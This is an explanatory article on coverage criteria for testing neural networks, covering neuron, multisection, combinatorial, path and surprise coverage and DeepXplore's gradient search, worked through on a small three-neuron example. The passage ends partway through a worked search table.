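# Generating Test Inputs from Uncovered Neural Network Activation Patterns

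## How neural network coverage works and what it leaves uncovered

In coverage-driven test generation, a tester runs existing test inputs through a neural network, records which of its internal parts respond, and then builds new inputs meant to activate the parts that stayed inactive. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers have measured since the 1960s how much of a program their tests execute. Researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) counted 89 relevant papers up to April 2025.

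### Neurons, layers and test sets

A neural network is a function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input to the network. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel. One or more hidden layers transform this data, and the output layer gives the answer, such as a score for each digit from 0 to 9.

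A common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is either on, with a positive activation, or off, with an activation of zero that contributes nothing to the next layer. An activation pattern is the joint state of several neurons on one input, for instance which are on and which are off.

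Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. Usually both sets come from one random split of the same data. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and a small network with 268 neurons classifies about 99% of the test images correctly.

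A random split can miss errors on rare inputs, though, because whatever is rare in the data is rare in the test set too. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced neuron coverage, illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture that strongly activates both, such as one of a clown, will rarely appear in a random sample, so if the network mistakes clowns for cars, an ordinary test is unlikely to reveal it.

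### Faults and oracles

A fault is a wrong output on an input that the network should handle. Much of the research has looked at only one kind, the adversarial example, which is an existing input altered slightly to make the output wrong. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this is too narrow. Networks also get unaltered inputs wrong, and developers also use "fault" for the causes of wrong outputs, such as a mistake in the model's code or a badly chosen training setting.

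A tester needs an oracle, a means of deciding whether an output is wrong. For a program that computes a tax bill, the specification can serve as the oracle, but neural networks tend to be used for tasks for which nobody could write a specification. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), the teaching document of an international certification body for software testers, describes a central difficulty in testing such systems, which is that the right answer may be a matter of judgement or too laborious for a person to check.

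The most direct oracle is a human label. Labeling takes a lot of effort, and for some tasks even experts struggle. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional will often have to run a suspicious file to tell whether it is malicious. A generator can produce thousands of unlabeled inputs, so most work on generation relies on oracles that require less human effort.

Differential testing is one such substitute. The tester feeds the same input to several networks built for the same job and looks for disagreement. If one driving network steers left where two others steer right, at least one of them is wrong. The method needs at least two networks and misses any mistake they all share. Pei and colleagues considered this a small problem in practice, arguing that developers mostly build and train their networks independently. That assumption is weaker when the networks learned from the same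 data. Disagreement also doesn't show which network is wrong, unless the tester trusts the majority.

The other substitute, metamorphic testing, checks that a harmless change to the input does not alter the output. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) mentions earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who blurred and sheared road images to look for errors in self-driving software. *DeepXplore* shows the kind of error this check can catch. A driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version of the same image. The change must actually be harmless, because a different decision may be right if the road is dark enough. The check also misses errors that a network makes both before and after the change.

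### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is the percentage of a program that runs when its tests run. Statement coverage counts the statements that at least one test has executed, and branch coverage tracks whether each if-statement has gone both ways. If a bug is on a line that runs only when the input equals one number out of four billion, random tests will almost never reach it, but the coverage report will list the line as not executed, and the tester can write an input for it. Coverage is useful because it identifies lines that never ran, about which the tests give no evidence. High coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, since a line can work for one value and fail for another.

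Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Odena and Goodfellow explain that the software running a network is essentially a sequence of matrix multiplications, and its branches depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices rather than their values. Two very different images will therefore often execute the same lines and take the same branches. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, including image classifiers, driving networks and malware detectors, and found that ten randomly picked inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each network.

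Neuron coverage counts neurons instead of lines of code. Each neuron transforms the output of earlier neurons, much as each statement in a program transforms the results of earlier statements, so a neuron that never becomes active would correspond to a line that never ran. By this measure, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the fifteen networks, and only 0.3% in the largest, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons.

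Pei and colleagues read the contrast as evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of how comprehensive a test is. The contrast shows that code coverage is useless here, but not that neuron coverage is a good replacement, because any quantity that stayed below 100% would have compared equally well. A second experiment offers somewhat more support. They ran pairs of MNIST digits through the 268-neuron network, where an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 45.9. The set of active neurons therefore carries information about which digit an image shows, but an inactive neuron could still be irrelevant to any fault.

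### The definition, and a network with three neurons

Let N be the set of neurons, T the test set, out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold on at least one test input:

NCov(T) = |{ n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T }| / |N|

(The formula as printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" in place of "for at least one x". The text around it makes plain that one input is enough.)

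A network small enough to work by hand shows what the number captures. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and its job is to tell whether x1 is the larger. It has three hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

The output is h1 − h2 + h3, and it should be positive exactly when x1 is larger than x2. Suppose the test set contains only (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4), shown in the first two rows below. The other rows are candidates for new tests.

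| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | yes |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | no |

The network passes both of its tests, and both activate only h1. At threshold 0, neuron coverage is 1/3, and h2 and h3 are the uncovered targets. Knowing that h3 is uncovered is useful because the network doesn't need it. The difference h1 − h2 always equals x1 − x2, which is already the right answer, so the correct output weight for h3 is 0. The two tests cannot reveal a wrong weight, just as they could not reveal a bug in a line of code that never ran, because while h3 is off, its weight could be 0, 1 or 50 without changing either output.

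The last row, (0.8, 0.9), activates both h2 and h3 and raises coverage to 100%. The output is positive although x2 is larger, so the new test reveals a fault. A metamorphic check also finds this fault, without anyone having to specify the correct output. Adding 0.2 to both inputs cannot change which is larger, but it changes the output from −0.1 at (0.6, 0.7) to 0.1 at (0.8, 0.9).

If the tester had added (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8) instead, coverage would also have reached 100%, but every output would have been correct. The fault occurs only when h2 and h3 are on together and h3 is stronger, and neuron coverage does not measure combinations. Finer criteria, which divide a neuron's range into parts or count several neurons jointly, are meant to close this gap.

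A coverage criterion lists targets inside a neural network and defines when a test set has reached each of them. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses coverage in general as the average score of the network's units, where each unit is scored on how it behaved over the whole test set. In neuron coverage, the simplest version, each unit is one neuron, which scores 1 if its highest activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Adding a test can never lower neuron coverage, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it. Kim and colleagues consider both properties essential.

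### Where the analogy is weak

A programmer writes a program's branches, each of which goes one way or the other, but a neural network has no written branches. An active neuron influences the next layer more or less strongly depending on its activation, and the tester chooses the threshold at which the neuron counts as reached.

The choice of threshold can make full coverage impossible. In the small network, h3 can never exceed 0.5, the value it takes when both inputs are 1. At a threshold of 0.5 or above, h3 is an infeasible target, one that no permitted input can reach, and coverage cannot exceed 2/3 however many tests the tester adds. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 in the comparison with code coverage, but where layers worked on different scales, they first rescaled the activations within each layer to run from 0 to 1. With this rescaling, the input (0.9, 0.8) gives h3 a value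 of 1 in the small network, well above the threshold.

Conventions like these probably explain part of a large discrepancy in the early figures. At their threshold, Pei and colleagues found that the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks, all of which classified more than 98% of the images correctly. Odena and Goodfellow, who count any positive activation, cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 randomly chosen MNIST images covered close to 100%. The networks may also have differed. Still, if 25 random images can nearly reach full coverage, the measure gives a test generator little guidance, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that incorrect behaviour in rare cases continued to appear after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

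A deeper problem is that a neuron's role is harder to identify than that of a line of code, which a programmer can read. The case for neuron coverage assumes that each neuron tends to pick out its own feature of the input, but Pei and colleagues concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a criterion based on paths through the network, adds that it is unclear whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision-making. Tests can reach every target and still miss part of the network's logic if the targets are too coarse, while targets that are too fine take a huge number of inputs to reach. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues add that a network can learn a spurious correlation and so produce correct activations for incorrect reasons, which counting active neurons will not reveal. They recommend using coverage to find untested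 areas, alongside other techniques.

### Three questions for the evidence

The easiest thing to establish is whether a generator can raise coverage. This requires measuring coverage before and after adding the generated inputs, and comparing the result with the coverage reached by the same number of random inputs. No oracle is needed to judge whether the network's outputs are correct, so a rise in coverage implies nothing about faults. The inputs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8) raised the small network's coverage from 1/3 to 100% but revealed no faults.

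Determining whether the new inputs are valid is harder. A valid input is of the kind the network is meant to process and has a meaning people can recognise. The input (1.4, 0.3) activates h3 but lies outside the permitted range, so nothing the network does with it counts as a fault. A range check catches this case but is not enough for images. An image can have legal pixel values and still show nothing recognisable, in which case there is no correct answer to check the network's output against.

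Testers ultimately want to know whether coverage helps reveal more faults than inputs made without it, for the same effort. Guo and colleagues say the whole approach assumes that it does, and they list the link between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open problems. The answer can be calculated for the small network. The faults fill the triangle where x1 is above 0.75 and x2 is at least as large as x1, which is 1/32 of the possible inputs, so a uniformly random input reveals a fault once in 32 tries on average. The inputs that activate h3, the uncovered neuron, make up 1/8 of the total and include the whole triangle, so a random choice among them reveals a fault once in four tries on average, or eight times as often.

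That gain exists only because the defect happens to be exposed by activating h3. If training had instead produced a defect exposed by h1, which the original tests already activated, there would be no particular reason to expect a search for h3 to beat random inputs. The calculation also leaves out the search's computing time, which could have gone into more random inputs, and the fact that someone may have to label the results. A fair experiment gives both methods the same budget, seed inputs, permitted alterations and oracle, and removes only the coverage objective from one of them.

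Other studies compare finished test sets to see whether coverage is higher where there are more errors. Ren and colleagues found that inputs that caused errors in language models added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones, which suggests that coverage was responding to novelty. Kim and colleagues see two workable ways to judge a coverage criterion. One is to measure how it responds to test sets that reveal different numbers of faults. The other is to build it into a test generator and count the faults the generator finds. They would prefer to use real faults of many kinds for either method, but no comprehensive benchmark of those exists yet, so they accept faults planted by a tool as a substitute.

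## How coverage criteria define an uncovered pattern

The two original tests, together with (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8), give the small network full neuron coverage at threshold 0, so this criterion leaves no target for a fifth test. However, the four tests have produced only three of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable joint on/off patterns of the network's three neurons.

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Inputs with this pattern | Example | In the four tests? | Wrong outputs |
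|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | x1 larger, sum at most 1.5 | (0.8, 0.2) | yes | none |
| off | on | off | x2 larger, sum at most 1.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | yes | none |
| on | off | on | x1 larger, sum above 1.5 | (0.9, 0.8) | yes | none |
| off | on | on | x2 larger, sum above 1.5 | (0.8, 0.9) | no | half |
| off | off | off | equal, sum at most 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | no | none |
| off | off | on | equal, sum above 1.5 | (0.8, 0.8) | no | all |
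| on | on | off | none | – | impossible | – |
| on | on | on | none | – | impossible | – |

The last two patterns are impossible because h1 is on only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 is on only when x2 is larger than x1. That leaves six reachable patterns, three of which are uncovered.

The fault at (0.8, 0.9) lies in an uncovered pattern, in which h2 and h3 are both on. A tester aiming for that pattern could instead find (0.6, 1.0), where h2 is 0.4, h3 is 0.1, and the output of −0.3 is correct. The network is wrong only where h3 is larger than h2, which is half of the inputs with this pattern. Covering a pattern therefore does not guarantee that its fault is revealed, and a second input with the same pattern would not increase coverage.

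Every input that produces the pattern with only h3 on gives a wrong output, so covering this pattern would certainly reveal a fault. But the pattern occurs only when x1 and x2 are exactly equal, and a generator that draws random numbers will practically never produce such a pair.

Which patterns are reachable depends on whether a neuron with a value of exactly zero counts as on or off. The table follows *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which counts it as off. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) counts a neuron as on whenever ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, which includes a sum of exactly zero. Under the survey's rule, a tie between x1 and x2 turns both h1 and h2 on, so "both on" becomes possible and "both off" becomes impossible. There are still six reachable patterns, but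 the set is different.

### Thresholds and scales

The threshold can affect neuron coverage more than the tests do. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports running standard test sets at four thresholds on two small digit classifiers (LeNet-1 and LeNet-5), a classifier of small colour photographs (ResNet20), and a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line (TinyTaxiNet).

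| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96.12% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.20 | 61.90% | 85.66% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.50 | 30.95% | 74.03% | 99.16% | 61.76% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 67.05% | 13.99% | 52.94% |

The same 10,000 images cover almost all of ResNet20 at a threshold of 0.50 but almost none of it at 0.75. A generator would therefore have far more of the network left to target at the higher threshold.

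Coverage also depends on the scale of each neuron's activation, which can change without affecting what the network computes. In the small network, multiplying h3's input weights and bias by ten gives h3 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 15), and reducing its output weight from 1 to 0.1 keeps every network output the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the four tests cover two of the three neurons before this change and all three after it, because h3 now reaches 2 at (0.9, 0.8).

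Rescaling activations within each layer, as Pei and colleagues did, removes differences in scale between layers but not between neurons in the same layer. If rescaling sets the largest activation in a layer to 1 on every input, at least one neuron per layer passes any threshold below 1, even if all the layer's original activations were small.

### Ranges, extremes and rankings

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the common threshold with a separate range for each neuron. They recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n on the training data, written low(n) and high(n). They call this range the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region.

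Their k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. Each section is a target, and a test set reaches it if at least one input gives the neuron a value there:

KMNCov(T, k) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

In the small network, we can treat each neuron's range as 0 to 1 and divide it into five equal sections, counting a value on a border as part of the upper section. In the four tests, h1 took the values 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0.1, which fill three sections. The uncovered targets for h1 are the sections from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1. Since h2 and h3 have each filled two sections, coverage is 7 out of 15.

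On three digit classifiers, the 10,000 MNIST test images filled between 64.5% and 70.4% of the sections at k = 1,000, and between 37.2% and 39.7% at k = 10,000. Coverage fell partly because an input gives each neuron a single value and so fills at most one of its sections. The 10,000 images could fill all 10,000 of a neuron's sections only if no two images shared one. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues used 5,000 photographs for the larger ImageNet classifiers, so coverage at k = 10,000 could not have exceeded 50%. They measured 13.5% on VGG-19 and 22.8% on ResNet-50.

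The corner-case region has two criteria. Neuron boundary coverage gives each neuron two targets, a value below low(n) and a value above high(n), and strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper one:

NBCov(T) = (upper corners reached + lower corners reached) / (2 × |N|)

SNACov(T) = (upper corners reached) / |N|

An uncovered corner means that no test has pushed the neuron past that end of its training range. This is normal when the test set comes from the same source as the training data, and Usman and colleagues interpret their low values on both criteria this way. Tests reach many of the other corners only by a small margin. In LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, the MNIST test images pushed 13.5% of the neurons above their training maximum, but only 1.4% when Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues raised the limit by half a standard deviation.

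Published corner coverage figures are hard to compare across studies. For the upper corners of LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set, *DeepGauge* reports 38.5% coverage, while Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. The two networks have the same design but differ in accuracy, and the studies probably also differ in what they count as a neuron.

The remaining *DeepGauge* criteria rank the neurons in a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. A neuron can be active on every test and still be uncovered if at least k others in its layer are more active each time. In the small network, h1 is the most active on the first two tests, h2 on (0.2, 0.8) and h3 on (0.9, 0.8), so top-1 coverage is complete.

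A top-k neuron pattern is the unordered set of the k most active neurons from each layer on a given input, and coverage is measured by counting distinct patterns. With k = 2, the input (0.8, 0.9), which the network gets wrong, and the input (0.6, 1.0), which it gets right, both give the set {h2, h3}. An ordered list would distinguish them, since h3 has the highest activation on one and h2 on the other, and in this network that order determines whether the answer is right.

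### Combinations within a layer

Testers of configurable software rarely try every combination of settings. They make sure that every pair or triple of settings has occurred in all its variants, because most failures come from interactions between a few parameters. Ma, Zhang and colleagues transferred this to neurons in a tool called DeepCT. They choose a number t, list every group of t neurons in a layer, and treat each of a group's 2^t on/off configurations as a target. Two formulas summarise the result:

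- sparse coverage = (groups with every configuration reached) / (all groups)
- dense coverage = (configurations reached) / (2^t × number of groups)

Their worked example has four neurons and four tests, which produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. Four of the six neuron pairs show all four configurations, so sparse coverage is 4/6, or about 67%. The first and third neurons are in the same state in every test, as are the second and fourth, so these two pairs are missing two configurations each. Dense coverage is therefore 20/24, or about 83%.

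The four tests reach 8 of the small network's 12 pair configurations, so dense coverage is 67%. They don't reach all four configurations of any pair, so sparse coverage is 0%. Three of the four uncovered configurations are reachable: h1 and h2 both off, h1 off with h3 on, and h2 and h3 both on. The fault-revealing input (0.8, 0.9) and the correct input (0.6, 1.0) both reach the last two.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* applies the idea across layers. It forms triples from two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires every on/off combination for each pair of neurons within a triple. This criterion was much harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. On three digit classifiers, ten random images achieved 8.9% coverage on average under the new criterion, compared with 30.5% under neuron coverage.

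### Paths across layers

A path takes one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, and a path criterion has a target for every combination of on and off neurons along it. Ren and colleagues count the targets by multiplying the widths of the k layers together, multiplying the result by 2^k, and summing over all possible starting layers. Three layers of 100 neurons contain a million three-neuron paths, which give eight million targets. Paths through five such layers give 320 billion.

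The small network has one hidden layer, so its longest paths lead from a hidden neuron to the output. If a positive output counts as on, there are three paths and 12 targets, and the four tests have reached seven. The uncovered targets include "h1 off, output on" and "h2 on, output on". An input can reach either of these only if x1 is not larger than x2 but the network classifies it as larger, so reaching either one reveals the fault. In a correct network, both would be unreachable. A tester who fails to reach such a target cannot tell from that alone whether the target is unreachable or the tests have missed a fault.

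That advantage comes from including the output, and most internal paths carry no such meaning. *NPC* criticizes these paths as syntactic, meaning that they follow the network's connections regardless of what the connected neurons contribute. Its own criteria use critical decision paths, which link the neurons most responsible for a decision. Guo and colleagues explain that the method finds these neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output backwards and assigns each neuron a share of it. One criterion measures how many of the distinct decision paths the tests have used, and the other measures how thoroughly the tests have varied the activations along each path. A related family of criteria, which includes sign-sign coverage, targets how a change in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer.

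### Distance from training activations

All the criteria so far divide activations into discrete states, so two inputs that fall into the same states count as identical, however different their activation values are. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. They list the activations of all the chosen neurons on one input, which they call the activation trace, and consider an input surprising if its trace is unlike the traces from training.

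Distance-based surprise is meant for classifiers. Let x be the new input and c the class the network assigns to it. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among training inputs that the network also assigns to c, find the one whose trace is closest to that of x. Call it a, and its distance from x dist_a.
2. Among training inputs assigned to any other class, find the one whose trace is closest to that of a. Call this distance dist_b.
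3. Divide: DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

A high surprise value means that x is far from its own class, relative to the gap between the classes. Suppose the four tests were the small network's whole training set. The faulty input (0.8, 0.9) has the trace (0, 0.1, 0.2). The network assigns it to "x1 larger", where the closest trace is (0.1, 0, 0.2), at a distance of 0.14. The nearest trace of the other class is 0.64 away from that closest trace, so the surprise is 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22. The same steps give 0.35 for (0.6, 1.0), which the network classifies correctly, so the correct input has a higher surprise than the faulty one.

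Likelihood-based surprise also works for tasks without classes, such as predicting a steering angle. It estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new trace, by placing a smooth bump on each of them and averaging the heights of the bumps at the new point. The surprise is the negative logarithm of this density:

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

To save computation, Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only one layer and drop neurons whose activations hardly varied in training. Neurons that stayed off throughout training have no variance, so this filter removes them, which is a problem for anyone looking for untested neurons.

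Surprise coverage turns these values into targets. The tester sets an upper bound U, divides the interval from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one test. An uncovered target is a range of surprise values that no test falls in. The upper bound is necessary because surprise has no natural maximum, and a very surprising input may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. The coverage percentage therefore depends partly on the bound the tester chooses. If a test set fills all five buckets up to U = 1 and has nothing beyond them, its coverage drops from 100% to 50% when the tester extends the scale to ten buckets and U = 2.

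### Two inputs under seven criteria

The table compares the two candidates for a fifth test under these definitions. Its last row uses the same four training inputs as above and five buckets up to U = 1.

| Criterion | Targets | Reached by the four tests | Added by (0.8, 0.9), wrong output | Added by (0.6, 1.0), correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
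| Five sections per neuron | 15 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs of neurons, on/off | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete on/off patterns | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Paths to the output | 12 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance-based surprise | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the five-section criterion, a generator would keep the correct input and discard the faulty one, because the faulty input puts h2 at 0.1 and h3 at 0.2, and other tests have already covered both sections. With ten sections, 0.1 would fall into an uncovered one, so the decision depends on k. It also depends on test order. If the tester runs (0.6, 1.0) first, the faulty input adds nothing under any of these criteria except paths.

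### Saturation and growth

A criterion saturates when a few ordinary tests reach nearly all its targets. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* found that two inputs achieved 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1 at threshold 0, because most inputs activate all its neurons. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) similarly objects that inputs from one class can saturate neuron coverage, so high coverage doesn't show whether the other classes are present. Its proposed criterion measures how activations spread and vary together, and is one of several later criteria built on covariance or causal links.

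Usman and colleagues keep the simple targets but count how many tests reach each one. In the small network, h1 was on in three of the four tests, while h2 and h3 were on in one each. The 100% coverage figure does not show this difference.

Finer criteria avoid saturation by multiplying the targets. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 targets under neuron coverage and a million under k-multisection coverage with k = 1,000. It contains 499,500 pairs of neurons, which makes 1,998,000 two-way on/off targets. Triples bring the number to about 1.3 billion, and the complete patterns number 2^1000, a figure with 302 digits. Ren and colleagues class the combination and path criteria as exponential in cost and leave them out of their experiments on language models. (The exponential growth is in the size of the group or the length of the path. For pairs alone, the number of targets grows with the square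 of the layer's width.)

If a criterion is fine enough, nearly every input covers a new pattern, so the number of covered patterns is close to the number of inputs. This happened with the top-k patterns in *DeepGauge*. Even with k = 1, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 distinct patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The criterion is too fine to be useful on these networks, because a generator that keeps every input with a new pattern would keep almost all of them. The same criterion can be coarse on a different network. On LeNet-1, 10,000 digits produced only 76 patterns with k = 1 and 3,716 with k = 3.

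Criteria can also fail to distinguish individual inputs. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that almost all individual tests have the same k-multisection coverage. An input that stays within the training ranges covers exactly one of each neuron's k sections, for a score of 1/k. With on/off pairs, every input scores exactly 25% because it puts each pair into one of four configurations. These criteria can rank an input only by the coverage it adds to earlier tests.

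### Targets that no input can reach

A coverage figure doesn't show whether an uncovered target is infeasible or the tests merely missed it. In the small network, h1 and h2 cannot both be on, so dense pair coverage cannot exceed 11/12. The maximum for sparse coverage is only 2/3, because one impossible configuration makes the whole pair count as uncovered.

Ranges cause the same problem. Since h3 never exceeds 0.5, two of its five sections between 0 and 1 stay empty, and only 13 of the network's 15 sections are reachable. Taking the range from the training data, as *DeepGauge* does, mostly avoids this. Corner cases bring the problem back, at least when the tester measures activations after ReLU. A neuron that was ever off in training has a minimum of zero, and its activation cannot go lower, so no input can reach its lower corner. If this holds for every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed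 50%. The VGG-19 results suggest that lower corners are harder to reach. The 5,000 photographs reached 4.6% of the upper corners, and the boundary coverage of 2.8% implies that they reached only about 1% of the lower ones.

Reachability is hard to decide for a neuron deep inside a large network. Failing to find a suitable input does not prove that none exists, and proving this requires formal verification. Huang and colleagues note that verification can be NP-hard even for simple constraints on inputs and outputs, so no known method is fast in every case.

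The distinction matters when someone acts on the coverage report. Usman and colleagues suggest pruning neurons that tests never cover. The small network's two original tests leave two neurons uncovered, h2 and h3, and neuron coverage does not distinguish between them. Removing h3 would repair the network, but removing h2 would double the share of inputs it gets wrong, from 1/32 to 1/16.

### What follows from the definitions alone

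One coverage criterion is stronger than another if reaching all its targets guarantees reaching all of the other's, which can be determined without an experiment. If every neuron can be both on and off, complete pair coverage guarantees complete neuron coverage at threshold 0, while the four tests show that the reverse is false. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria based on how neurons in adjacent layers affect one another, and argues that these are stronger than neuron coverage and its *DeepGauge* extensions, which consider neurons individually. Such rankings apply only to complete coverage, which is rarely achievable for a strong criterion on a large network. They do not imply that 40% coverage on a strong criterion is better than 90% on a weak one.

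Some criteria depend on the scale of a neuron's activation. Multiplying the activation of h3 by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the network's function and all on/off patterns unchanged. The k-multisection targets also stay the same, provided that their ranges come from the training data and scale with the activation. The change does affect criteria that use thresholds above zero, rankings within a layer or distances between traces.

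Coverage can rise partly because the test set is larger. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 MNIST test images, and 10,000-multisection coverage of LeNet-4 rose from 39.7% to as much as 52.3%. They took this as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But adding 10,000 more ordinary digits would also have raised coverage, so only the difference between the two increases can be attributed to the adversarial examples.

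Complete coverage guarantees that a test set reveals a fault only if every input that reaches some target gives a wrong output. In the small network, the pattern with only h3 on meets this condition, as do two of the paths. No single neuron or five-way section does, and tests can cover all 13 reachable sections without producing a wrong output. For a trained network, nobody has a complete record of which inputs give wrong outputs, so testers have to measure how often faults fall in uncovered targets.

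## Gradient search toward inactive neurons

Once a coverage report has listed the inactive neurons, the tester needs inputs that activate them. Altering inputs at random may take a long time, but a computer can calculate how fast a neuron's value changes as each number in the input changes. This list of rates is the neuron's gradient with respect to the input, and moving the input a small step along it raises the neuron's value. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights for fixed inputs, but this search leaves the weights unchanged.

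Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore on this idea in 2017. Later tools kept the gradient step and mainly changed which neurons it targets.

### The search loop in DeepXplore

DeepXplore needs several networks trained for the same task, a pool of unlabeled seed inputs, and a record of the neurons that its generated tests have activated so far. It then works as follows:

1. Take a seed that all the networks assign to the same class, c.
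2. Pick one network at random, network j, whose answer the search will try to change.
3. Pick a neuron n at random from those that are still inactive.
4. Calculate the gradient of a joint objective with respect to the input.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the altered input will still obey the constraints of the domain.
6. Multiply the gradient by a step size s and add it to the input.
7. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the input as a test, update the coverage record and move on to the next seed. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

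The run ends when coverage reaches the level the tester asked for. An input that activates a new neuron while the networks still agree does not become a test.

The joint objective has three terms:

objective(x) = (sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k other than j) − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron. Raising the first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, and the minus sign pushes network j away from it. A larger λ1 gives more weight to changing network j's answer relative to keeping the others the same. λ2 sets the weight of activating the inactive neuron relative to producing disagreement, and at λ2 = 0 the search ignores coverage. Pei and colleagues wanted both goals because high coverage alone may reveal few errors, and a search for disagreement alone may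 keep finding the same error.

The constraints in step 5 are meant to keep the inputs valid. For images, DeepXplore can brighten or darken the whole picture by changing every pixel equally, cover one rectangle, or scatter small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it may only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions, so that the app loses no functions.

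### A search from (0.8, 0.2)

In the small network from the earlier sections, the two original tests leave h3 inactive. Before ReLU, its value is x1 + x2 − 1.5, so the gradient is 1 for each input. A search whose only objective is to activate h3 adds the same amount to x1 and x2. With steps of 0.1 and values clipped at 1, it moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.3), (1, 0.4), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.6). The value before ReLU is 0 at the third step and 0.1 at the fourth, which activates h3. Neuron coverage rises from 1/3 to 2/3, but the output of 0.5 is correct because x1 is still larger than x2.

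DeepXplore would continue, since it also requires the networks to disagree. Suppose a second network computes h1 − h2, which is always right, and use the outputs in place of the confidences. Set λ1 = 1, λ2 = 0.1 and s = 1, and suppose the tool tries to change the correct network's answer and picks h3 as the neuron to activate every time.

| Step | Input | h3 before ReLU | Faulty network | Correct network |
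|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (1, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0.6) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
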